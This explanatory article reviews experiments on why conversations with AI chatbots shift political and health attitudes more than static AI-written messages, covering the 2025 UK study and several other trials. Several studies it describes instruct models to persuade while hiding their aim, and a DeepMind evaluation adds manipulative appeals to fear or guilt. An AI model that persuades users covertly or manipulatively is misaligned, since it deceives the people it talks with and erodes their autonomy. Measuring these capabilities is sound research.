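# Why conversation with an AI chatbot persuades more than a static AI-written message

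## How much more did conversation persuade, and did the change last?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which enables it to write prose and answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people exchange messages with an LLM. Someone who wants to change political opinions can use an LLM to write a static message, such as a leaflet, email or post, which people can read but not answer. Or they can have the LLM hold a conversation of several turns, each made up of one message from the person and the model's reply. Human canvassers are scarce and expensive, while an LLM can talk with any number of people at once, so it matters a good deal whether conversation works better than a static message.

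Researchers usually measure persuasion with a survey experiment. They ask people for their opinion on an issue, show some of them an argument, and ask again. A computer assigns people to groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance. The control group sees nothing persuasive, and is needed because people's answers drift a little between the two surveys even when nobody argues with them. The persuasive effect is the average attitude in the treated group minus the average attitude in the control group, measured in the direction argued for. On a scale from 0 to 100, one point of that difference is one percentage point (pp). The conversation advantage is the persuasive effect of a conversation minus that of a static message.

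The main measurement of conversation's advantage over static messages comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues. Hackenburg works at Oxford and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Tappin is at the London School of Economics, and their co-authors include researchers at Stanford and MIT. The team posted a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the paper on 4 December 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, 2025).

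Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team ran three experiments with adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 models and 707 political stances. The experiments involved 42,357 people; the headline figure of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined. The team mostly studied other questions, such as whether larger models persuade better. They compared conversation with a static message as a preliminary check on the project's premise, and only a small part of the sample read a static message.

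### One participant's path

All participants came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In Study 1, the first experiment, they began by writing a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and an LLM screened out people whose answers were incoherent. The rest gave details such as their age, education and party. A computer then randomly assigned each person one of ten policy stances. One was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more, and another was that police should have live facial recognition in public spaces. The researchers took the stances from YouGov polls. They chose ones with moderate public support, which left room for answers to move in either direction, and balanced left-leaning and right-leaning stances.

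Participants then answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they opposed or supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. The attitude score is the average of the three, where 100 means complete agreement with the stance. Participants also explained their view in their own words.

Study 1 then assigned participants at random, with a 75 percent chance of a political conversation with one of 13 models, a 5 percent chance of a static message, and a 20 percent chance of being in the control group. Most of the control group also chatted with a model, about dogs, cats, smartphones or working from home, and the rest read a non-political text. If merely spending time with a chatbot made people more agreeable, most of the control group would show that effect too.

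In the political conversations, the model spoke first. Its instructions were to win support for the stance whatever the participant initially thought, to make existing supporters agree more, and to not reveal its aim. Participants had to complete two turns and could continue to ten, but they earned the same fee if they stopped at two. Across all three experiments, they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Participants in the static condition read a single text of about 200 words, which takes most people about a minute. Everyone then answered the three attitude questions again, gave reasons for any change, and read a debriefing on the study's purpose.

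When participants answer the same questions twice within minutes, as they do in nearly all experiments of this type, some guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. A control group that has heard no argument does little to correct for this. The problem may well affect the conversation and static-message conditions equally, in which case it doesn't bias the comparison between them. But people could also be more polite to a chatbot that has just argued with them for nine minutes than to a block of text, which would inflate the advantage of conversation. Answers given weeks later are less affected.

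### Who read the static message, and what the model had to work with

Only Studies 1 and 3 had a static condition. In Study 1, 1,503 people read a message written by the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and completed the final questions. The researchers compared them with 6,686 people who had talked to the same model. Study 3 used messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and compared 926 readers with 2,625 people in conversation. It also replaced the ten stances with 697 others, on issues ranging from hospital waiting times to relations with China. This broader set makes it harder to attribute the result to a lucky choice of topics.

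Half of the GPT-4.5 conversations in Study 3 used an extra system that scored several candidate replies at each turn and sent the most persuasive one. The static messages had no such help, so Hackenburg and colleagues excluded those conversations to keep the comparison fair.

The model received similar written instructions in both formats. It was to persuade the user to support a named stance without revealing that goal, and in the static version it was to do so "in a single 200-word message". In both formats the model received facts about the participant half of the time. The remaining difference is that each conversation also got one of eight randomly assigned instructions on how to persuade, such as citing evidence, telling stories or listening first, while the static messages got none.

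The model had more guidance in conversation, but the supplementary tables suggest that this accounts for very little of the advantage. One of the eight instructions was to be as persuasive as possible, which is about what the static writer was told. Some of the other seven worked better than this plain instruction and some worked worse. On average, the eight were about 0.3pp more persuasive than the plain instruction in Study 1 and slightly less persuasive in Study 3. (Both averages cover all the models in each study, so they are only a guide to GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.) A conversation also contains more text and takes more time than a static message. That difference is built into the design, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the back-and-forth itself.

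### The size of the advantage

Conversation with GPT-4o moved attitudes 2.94 percentage points (pp) further than GPT-4o's static message did. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 1.45 to 4.43pp. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.60pp, with an interval from 2.55 to 4.65pp. In relative terms, Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the static message for GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive for GPT-4.5.

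Suppose the control group in Study 3 had ended with an average attitude of 50. The people who read GPT-4.5's message would then have averaged about 56.9, and the people who talked with GPT-4.5 about 60.5. The message effect is 6.9pp and the conversation effect is 10.5pp. The difference of 3.6pp is 52 percent of 6.9, so the conversation effect was 52 percent larger. This does not mean that anyone moved by 52 points or that half of the participants changed sides. The 200-word message achieved about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation.

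These effects are averages over people whose initial agreement with the stance varied widely. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by only ten points. In conversations on the broader set of issues, about three-quarters of all the persuasive conversations in the project, the average effect was 9.4pp, but it was 15.2pp among participants who initially disagreed with the stance.

The reported 41 percent advantage of conversation over a static message for GPT-4o does not match the other published figures. The July preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave this percentage without the message effect used to calculate it. The manuscript that *Science* accepted gives a message effect of 6.1pp, which would make the 2.94pp advantage 48 percent. The mismatch seems to arise because the two numbers come from different groups of people. The 2.94pp comes from everyone in the two conditions who finished the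 first session, while the 6.1pp comes from a table of participants who also answered a follow-up survey a month later. Within that table, the conversation effect is 8.80pp and the message effect is 6.05pp, an advantage of 2.75pp, or 45 percent.

So neither table yields 41 percent. Another table gives a conversation effect of 8.43pp for all GPT-4o participants in that part of Study 1. The 41 percent would follow if the message effect in the same group were about 6.0pp, but that is a guess from arithmetic. It seems safest to say that the advantage of conversation with GPT-4o was between 2.5 and 3pp, or 40 to 50 percent. The GPT-4.5 figures are consistent, since subtracting 3.60pp from the conversation effect of 10.51pp gives the 6.9pp that the manuscript reports.

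Some participants quit after random assignment but before the final questions. In Study 1, 4.3 percent dropped out of the static condition and 3.1 percent dropped out of the GPT-4o conversations. In Study 3, the rates were 3.2 percent for the static message and 3.8 percent for GPT-4.5. Uneven dropout can bias a randomized comparison, for instance if people irritated by an argument are the ones who leave. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that every dropout had kept their original opinion. Conversation's advantage was still 3.09pp for GPT-4o and 3.44pp for GPT-4.5, so dropout is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

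The participants were a convenience sample of people who had signed up to do paid surveys and had passed a writing test. When the researchers reweighted their analysis of model size to match the 2021 census on age, sex and education, the results hardly changed. But no reweighting can correct for a willingness to type out political opinions for money. Hackenburg and colleagues argue, citing earlier comparisons of crowd-workers with nationally representative samples, that the relative sizes of effects carry over to the wider population even where the absolute sizes do not. If they are right, the finding that conversation persuades roughly 50% more than a message is more reliable than the figure of 10.5 points.

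The age of the models also limits these findings. OpenAI has released several newer generations since GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and even an update to the same model can change how persuasive it is. In Study 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 11.76pp in conversation, compared with 8.62pp for the August 2024 version. The researchers collected no static messages from the March version, so they couldn't measure whether conversation's advantage over static messages also changed. The advantage would widen if the update improved only conversation, but might stay the same if it improved persuasion in any format.

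### One month later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants of Study 1 again after a month and asked the same attitude questions. About two-thirds returned, judging by the sample sizes implied by the supplementary tables. The first of Study 1's two rounds used the ten stances and included the static message. The second drew from the broader set of stances, and all its political conversations were with GPT-4o. The table gives the persuasive effects among those who returned, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

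| Treatment (GPT-4o) | Right after | One month later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round | 8.80pp (8.03 to 9.57) | 3.17pp (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Static message, first round | 6.05pp (4.95 to 7.15) | 3.00pp (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |
| Conversation, second round | 8.99pp (8.42 to 9.55) | 3.75pp (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |

The paper's main text cites the 36 and 42 percent as evidence of durable attitude change, which is reasonable. Three points on a 100-point scale is a small effect, but it is clearly more than zero a month after a single conversation of a few minutes. People who returned had been slightly more responsive initially (8.80pp, against 8.43pp in the full group), but the difference is too small to change the conclusion.

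The static message's effect also lasted, and a larger share of it remained than of the conversation's effect. Among participants who returned after a month, the conversation's effect was 3.17pp and the message's was 3.00pp, so the conversation's advantage had shrunk from 2.75pp to 0.17pp. The one-month figure for the message appears only in the supplement.

A direct comparison of the two conditions, which also includes the first-session answers of people who never came back, gives nearly the same result. Conversation's advantage starts at 2.94pp and falls by 2.84pp, to 0.10pp. The interval for the fall (0.47 to 5.21pp) excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

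It is less clear how much of the advantage, if any, lasted. Given the standard errors in that comparison, the difference at one month could be anywhere from about 1.7pp in the message's favour to about 1.9pp in the conversation's. The range is wide partly because this analysis seems to lack the researchers' usual adjustment for baseline attitudes. Its standard error for the first session is 0.76pp with about 8,200 people, whereas the equivalent analysis in Study 3 had a standard error of 0.54pp with fewer than half as many. The data are hard to reconcile with a lasting advantage near the original 2.94pp, but they are compatible with a smaller one.

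The point estimates also suggest that the extra effect of conversation faded faster than the rest, but the follow-up is too imprecise to rule out that both faded at the same rate. If the effects of the conversation and the static message had each kept 40 percent of their initial size, the advantage of conversation would have dropped from 2.94pp to about 1.2pp. Both that drop and the remaining advantage lie inside the intervals.

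All of this evidence comes from one model, ten stances and perhaps a thousand people who read a static message and returned for the follow-up. Only Study 1 had a follow-up, so it is unknown whether GPT-4.5's larger advantage would have lasted any better.

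## Do other experiments find the same advantage?

The UK measurements all come from one team, which used its own survey questions and one recruitment website. Researchers at Brigham Young University got a different result in a similar comparison, published two months before that team posted its preprint. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded people about as well as a single message from it.

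### Two American experiments

Argyle and colleagues ran both their experiments in May 2024. One was about immigration and had 1,862 participants, and the other was about teachers' political views in school classrooms and had 1,819. The samples roughly matched the US census on gender, age and race, and were evenly balanced between Republicans and Democrats. Participants who leaned toward one side of the issue received arguments for the other.

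A computer assigned each person to one of four treatments or to a control group that read or chatted about board games. Two treatments were persuasive messages, one generic and one that GPT-4 tailored to details such as the person's age, religion, job and party. The other two were six-turn conversations with GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 argued its case directly. In the other, it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that leads people to voice their own reasons for changing, and was instructed not to introduce any new arguments.

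Nearly all the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4pp, and neither kind of conversation was clearly better than a message. The researchers had predicted that the motivational interview would do best, followed by the direct conversation, the tailored message and the generic message. Instead, the motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

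This contradicts the UK result only if the American experiments were large enough to detect a similar advantage. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5pp, so they should have detected an advantage of 3pp. But their messages had smaller effects than the UK ones. An advantage of 41 to 52 percent on an effect of 2.5 to 4pp would be only 1.0 to 2.1pp, and much of that range is near or below the 1.5pp threshold. Their results are therefore evidence against a fixed 3pp advantage for conversation, but they are compatible with a proportional one.

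Even the 1.5pp threshold may be optimistic. With about 310 people per treatment, an experiment can detect a 1.5pp difference four times out of five only if the standard deviation of people's attitude changes (a measure of their spread) is about 7pp or less. The standard error in the UK project's Study 3 implies a spread of about 14pp. If the Americans' attitude changes varied that much, a single experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3pp or more. They may have varied less, because participants chose from seven fixed options, and people often choose the same one twice.

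The two projects also differed in design:

| | Argyle and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o (Study 1), GPT-4.5 (Study 3) |
| Turns | Exactly six | Two to ten, as the participant chose |
| Time in conversation | A few minutes at most | Nine minutes on average |
| Issues | One per experiment | Ten (Study 1), 697 (Study 3) |
| Readers of a static message | About 310 per type of message in each experiment | 1,503 (Study 1), 926 (Study 3) |
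| Effect of a static message | About 2.5 to 4pp | About 6 to 7pp (Study 1, where the published figures disagree), 6.9pp (Study 3) |

The American static messages were about half as persuasive as the British ones, so whatever made the American effects small was not specific to conversation. The topics are probably one reason, since immigration and classroom politics divide Americans by party and many people will have heard the arguments before.

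Other differences could have made the conversations less persuasive. GPT-4 was told to act as an expert in persuasion in both formats, but in the direct conversation it was also told to mimic how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. The conversations also fit six turns into a few minutes, so either the replies had to be short or participants had to read them quickly.

There is some evidence that the length and speed of an AI's replies affect how much it persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, and in one condition slowed the AI down to human speed. The AI then wrote about 55 words per reply after a wait of a minute and a half, instead of 294 words almost instantly. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, more than the whole advantage of conversation in the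 2025 study. The 2026 experiment had different models and no static message, so the two numbers are only loosely comparable. Still, a conversation made of short replies could plausibly persuade no better than a good static message.

### A meta-analysis with a different outcome

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) statistically combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The difference between one-shot messages and interactive conversations was -0.048 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.200 to 0.101. Because the interval includes zero, this result does not show a clear advantage for conversation.

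However, each of the 12 comparisons measures how persuasive an LLM was relative to human persuaders. The -0.048 means that LLMs did very slightly worse against humans when both wrote single messages than when both held conversations. If conversation made both LLMs and humans 3pp more persuasive, the gap between them would be the same in both formats, and the meta-analysis would show no difference. Its null result therefore doesn't show whether an LLM persuades better in conversation than in a static message.

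The pooled studies also differed in model and topic. All the comparisons with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all those with Anthropic's Claude used conversations. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its single messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model and topic together, the difference grew to -0.494 in favour of conversation. But that analysis estimates six quantities from 12 data points, and they warn that it may be fitting chance patterns. The number of conditions in each format is also uncertain, because the analysis of format gives eight one-shot and four interactive conditions, while the list of included studies shows seven and five.

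### Conversation against prepared arguments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest direct comparison since the UK study, with nine experiments and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to split an investment between two funds, or on which of two food supplements to take. They then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or flipped over a set of cards with prepared arguments. In both conditions, the arguments favoured one side.

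Akbulut and colleagues tested two versions of the conversation. In one, they gave the model a hidden goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent information, which makes this version the closer match to an ordinary persuasive chatbot. In the other, they told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table shows the share of participants who moved in the intended direction, calculated from the researchers' published counts.

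| Topic and outcome | Cards | Conversation | Conversation with manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: others who moved further in favour | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: opponents who changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: others who moved further in favour | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: opponents who changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
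| Health: others who moved further in favour | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On policy and finance, both kinds of conversation clearly beat the cards. People who had discussed a policy with the model were also more willing to sign a petition in line with its goal (39 percent after the ordinary conversation, compared with 34 percent after the cards). On health, the ordinary conversation strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did.

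Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were unusually effective because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Participants also rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable on this topic (2.8 out of 5) than on policy (4.3).

The policy result agrees with the UK finding in direction, but it is not a replication. The cards held short separate arguments, whereas the UK participants read a continuous text by the same model that held the conversations. All participants saw persuasive material, so there is no untreated control group for calculating each format's effect. The measure of changing sides is also crude, because it counts a move from 49 to 51 as a success but not a move from 10 to 45.

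### Health trials with one message or a leaflet

A trial on bowel cancer screening is closer to the UK design, because the same model produced both formats. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who said they had never completed a screening test. One group read a single message by GPT-4.1, and another talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to use motivational interviewing. Both formats took account of details such as age and gender, and everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the material. The chatbot group spent about three minutes longer than the message group.

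Participants rated how likely they were to take a stool test within a year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group that read a short story, the chatbot raised this intention by about 13.8 points and the message by about 12.9. The difference of 0.9 points has a 90 percent confidence interval from -3.05 to 4.82. A 41 percent advantage over the message, as in the UK, would have been 5.3 points. That is just above the interval, so an advantage that large is hard to reconcile with this trial, though one of 3 points is still possible. On intention to have a colonoscopy, the chatbot did about 1.3 points worse than the message, with an interval from -4.52 to 1.89, so a 3-point advantage for conversation is unlikely.

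Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether the two formats were equivalent, which requires more than failing to find a difference, and could not show that they were. They instructed their chatbot to use the interviewing style that had done worst in the American political experiments, although in practice it spent much of its time giving information.

Another trial from the same group compared chatbots with good human-made material. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or might not have. Some read about 600 words of government health material. Others talked for at least three minutes with one of two GPT-4o chatbots, which had access to the parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

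The government material raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations. The chatbot with GPT-4o's normal style raised it by 0.48, and a version limited to three sentences per reply raised it by 0.33. After 45 days, the government material still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had a detectable one. About a fifth of the parents in the chatbot groups gave no answer right after the conversation, compared with an eighth of those assigned to the government material, so the comparison relies partly on statistical estimates of the missing answers.

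This trial doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the static text had different authors and probably different content. But it does show that a chatbot that can reply doesn't always persuade people more than a well-made leaflet. The follow-up results also fit the UK evidence, in which the static message's effect lasted at least as well as the conversation's.

### The same facts in each format

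In most of these comparisons, the conversation could contain arguments that the static text lacked. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that difference in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for using public transport, each with a supporting fact, and presented them as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based adventure game. Software checked that the chatbot and the game had covered all five facts before participants could finish.

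Of the 14 people who used the chatbot, 11 said that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read the essay, a statistically significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they intended to act or believed that acting would help. In a quiz a day later, chatbot users answered an average of 2.93 of five questions correctly, game players 2.60 and essay readers 2.07, but those differences could be due to chance.

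The trial could have missed even large effects because its analysis included only 43 people, most of them young and recruited through a university. The researchers also asked people whether their attitudes had changed, instead of comparing ratings from before and after. The chatbot received the highest ratings for enjoyment, and people who enjoyed it may have overstated how much their attitudes changed.

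Conversation can also have an effect when the model isn't trying to persuade anyone. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend a decision. The rest read fixed text based on output from the same three models. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task the difference had almost disappeared. This is evidence that the format itself can matter, though for people's stated values rather than their opinions on policy. Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a biased writing assistant changed attitudes more when it was interactive than when people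 saw the same suggestions as static text.

### How far the result has been replicated

The UK team found the advantage twice, with two models and two sets of issues. No other team appears to have reproduced it in a study of political opinions where the same model produced both the message and the conversation. Argyle and colleagues came closest to that design, but their experiments were too small to rule out a proportional advantage. The DeepMind policy experiments support the direction of the UK result but can't confirm its size.

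In most of the comparisons where conversation was no more persuasive than a static message, the exchange was brief or the chatbot was told to interview people more than argue with them. The UK conversations were longer, and the model's task was to win the argument. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but the studies also differ in topic, model and quality of the static text. Argyle and colleagues tested two styles of conversation against static messages from the same model. Even the direct style had no clear advantage, though the conversations in both styles were short. None of these studies assigned people to shorter or longer conversations and also included a static message from the same model.

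## What in a conversation could produce the advantage?

The 2025 UK study measured the conversation advantage but did not isolate its cause. Compared with the static message, a conversation simultaneously gave people more text, more time, probably more facts, and replies to what they had written. Most of the evidence on causes comes from comparing one kind of conversation with another. Those comparisons show why some conversations persuade more than others, but the same factors may not explain why conversation persuades more than a static message.

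### More facts

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI conversations persuade mainly by supplying information. They measured information density as the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot made in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to list these claims, which produced 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in 198 of the chatbot's replies, and their average counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the professionals'.

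The main evidence comes from the eight randomly assigned instructions on how to persuade. One told the model to lead with facts, evidence and research findings that the participant was unlikely to know. It did best, with a persuasive effect of 10.60pp, compared with 8.34pp for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Other instructions that produced more claims also tended to do better. On average, each extra claim per conversation went with another 0.30pp of persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, which covers anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. (The July preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.)

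At 0.30pp per claim, the conversations contained too few claims to explain GPT-4o's whole 2.94pp advantage. A conversation would need about ten more claims than the static message, but the average conversation in the project contained only 5.6 in total. The version of GPT-4o that wrote the static messages in Study 1 made just three or four claims per conversation, which would account for about 1pp, or a third of the advantage, even if its message contained none.

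The number of claims could explain more of the advantage for GPT-4.5, which made about ten claims per conversation. Ten claims would account for 3pp of its 3.60pp advantage, but again only if its static message contained none, which is unlikely for 200 words of political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues describe extracting claims only from conversations, so the actual difference in the number of claims between the formats is unknown.

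The 0.30pp figure is also a shaky estimate of how much one more fact persuades, because the instructions changed the style of the conversation as well as the number of claims. In Study 3, conversations that appealed to social norms contained about 12 claims, compared with about four under the basic instruction, but were 0.9pp less persuasive. Models that made more claims weren't reliably more persuasive either. The table covers the four models in Study 3, with claim counts averaged over the eight instructions.

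| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3.9 | 89% | 8.62pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.0 | 81% | 10.51pp |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.7 | 76% | 11.76pp |
| Grok-3, from xAI | 15.8 | 69% | 9.05pp |

Grok-3 made the most claims and was less persuasive than two models that made fewer.

A conversation can also persuade without many checkable facts, for example by appealing to fairness. In the second round of Study 1, GPT-4o was instructed in some conversations to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens. These conversations contained less than one checkable claim on average, compared with eight when GPT-4o was instructed to use facts. Attitudes after the two kinds of conversation differed by only 3.3pp. GPT-4o's average effect in that round was about 9pp, so the conversations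 with almost no checkable claims must still have moved people by roughly 7 or 8pp.

Participants' impressions fit the information account better than the claim counts do. Persuasion correlated more strongly with agreement that "I feel like I learned a lot" (0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00) than with the number of claims. But people may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their minds.

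### Knowing the person and answering objections

A model in conversation can also adapt to the person, which is hard to do in a text written beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one form of this, personalization, by giving the model facts about the participant in advance. In Study 1 these were the participant's initial score and written reasons for it. The later studies added details such as age, party and political knowledge, and used personalized data in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. Personalization added 0.43pp on average, and no version added more than 1pp.

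Knowing facts about participants in advance can't explain the conversation advantage, because the model also had those facts for half of the static messages. The experiment measured only the value of having the facts before the conversation starts, because a participant in an ordinary conversation can reveal them in the first turn or two. It didn't measure the value of hearing an objection and answering it, so the small effect of knowing the facts in advance doesn't show that adapting to people is useless.

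Theories of argument by psychologists such as Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber suggest that answering objections matters. A writer has to guess what will trouble the reader, and a wrong guess leaves the real objection unanswered. In conversation, the persuader hears the objection and can respond to it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, applied a similar idea to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. They suspected that earlier attempts at correction had failed because the counterevidence was not compelling or tailored enough. After GPT-4 Turbo discussed the evidence with each person, belief fell by about 20 percent. Because this is the effect of the whole dialogue, it doesn't show how much the replies added to a good written rebuttal.

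The UK project's work on post-training provides an indirect hint. The system used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how persuasive a reply would be, to choose among several candidate replies. With the open-source Llama models, this system raised the persuasive effect by 2.32pp but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30pp per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35pp. The rest must have come from some other quality of the chosen replies, which may have answered the participant better or just been better written. The gain was much smaller, 0.63pp, for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively.

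Conversation might also make people think harder, since they have to put their own views into words. The Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory from the 1980s, distinguishes attitude change that comes from thinking carefully about arguments from attitude change that comes from surface cues, such as how expert the source seems. Change that comes from careful thought usually lasts longer. If deeper thought produced the conversation advantage, the advantage should have lasted. But it had almost vanished at the one-month follow-up, although that estimate was imprecise.

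The deep canvassing result supports the same conclusion. That instruction did the most to make participants reflect, but it was 1.53pp less persuasive than the basic one. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the problem may be AI listeners, whom people may see as less empathic, rather than the technique.

### Time, attention and arguing back

A simpler possibility is that conversation holds people's attention for longer. Someone can skim a 200-word message, but it is hard to converse without reading at least some of the replies. The bowel cancer screening trial, which made everyone spend at least three minutes on the material, found only a small and uncertain advantage for conversation. That result is consistent with the attention explanation, but the trial also differed from the UK study in its topic and the chatbot's style.

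Participants in the UK study chose when to stop, so those who continued to ten turns may have been more interested, or more open to persuasion, from the start. Comparing long conversations with short ones therefore would not settle whether the additional turns increased persuasion.

People may also argue less with a machine. In experiments published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2026, Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and his co-author Jung had participants discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants believed they were talking with an AI and others with a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position. Participants who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their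 minds more (Tomaino, 2026, *From People to Prompts*).

In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its programming. Tomaino argues that people therefore see little point in trying to change its mind, and that because they aren't working to defend their own view, they become more open to the opposing one.

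This explains why an AI might persuade more than a human in conversation, but it doesn't directly explain why conversation persuades more than a static message, because both of Tomaino's groups had conversations. People reading a static message can't change the writer's mind either, so by the same reasoning they should also have little motive to argue back. The finding may instead explain why a possible drawback of conversation matters less with an AI. Conversation invites people to defend their position, which could make them harder to persuade, but they may not bother to defend it to an AI.

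### Slowing the AI down

The strongest evidence about the volume of information comes from the 2026 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included ordinary Prolific users, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In the experiments on political attitudes, the AI persuaded more than every human group, by between 4.6pp (over the debaters) and 8.2pp (over the ordinary users).

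Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7pp, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the AI was still 4.1pp ahead.

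That lead disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' writing speed and message length. The difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0pp, with an interval from -1.7 to 1.6pp. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants rated it about 12 points lower (out of 100) on how strong its arguments were and how much they learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much.

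The slowed AI was still having a conversation, so this result shows that conversation alone does not make an AI as persuasive as it can be. It also weakens the idea that time and turns matter in themselves. Conversations with the slowed AI averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 at full speed, and participants waited much longer for each reply. The amount of text changed most, falling from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350.

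UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 also wrote more than human persuaders, with eight sentences to their two, and made more arguments. But the article lists concrete help, such as naming particular vegan brands or universities, among the main reasons for GPT-4's success. Such help depends on knowing what the other person needs, so the effects of greater length and better replies can be hard to separate.

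The slowed condition doesn't fully separate the effect of facts from other causes either. The AI's messages became both shorter and slower, and participants rated the AI 7.5 points more humanlike. Tomaino's reasoning implies that people who thought they were talking with a human would have argued back more. Shorter messages and longer waits may also have given them more chance to do so. Still, when Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the number of claims and words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

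Another possible explanation is that the AI's long, rapid messages persuade because people have little chance to examine them. If so, the AI's effect should fade faster than that of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept 14 percent of its initial effect and the humans 5 percent, so there was no sign that the AI's effect faded faster.

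These experiments had no static message for comparison, so they can't show what the conversational format contributes. The slowed AI produced about 350 words per conversation and moved attitudes by about 9.7pp, more than the 6 to 7pp from the 200-word messages in the 2025 study. The back-and-forth may add to the effect, but the difference could also come from the models, which were newer and all instructed to rely on facts. A fair test would have the same model present the same 1,900 words of argument as static text. If people read it all and changed their minds just as much, the main benefit of conversation would be that it gets people to read so much.

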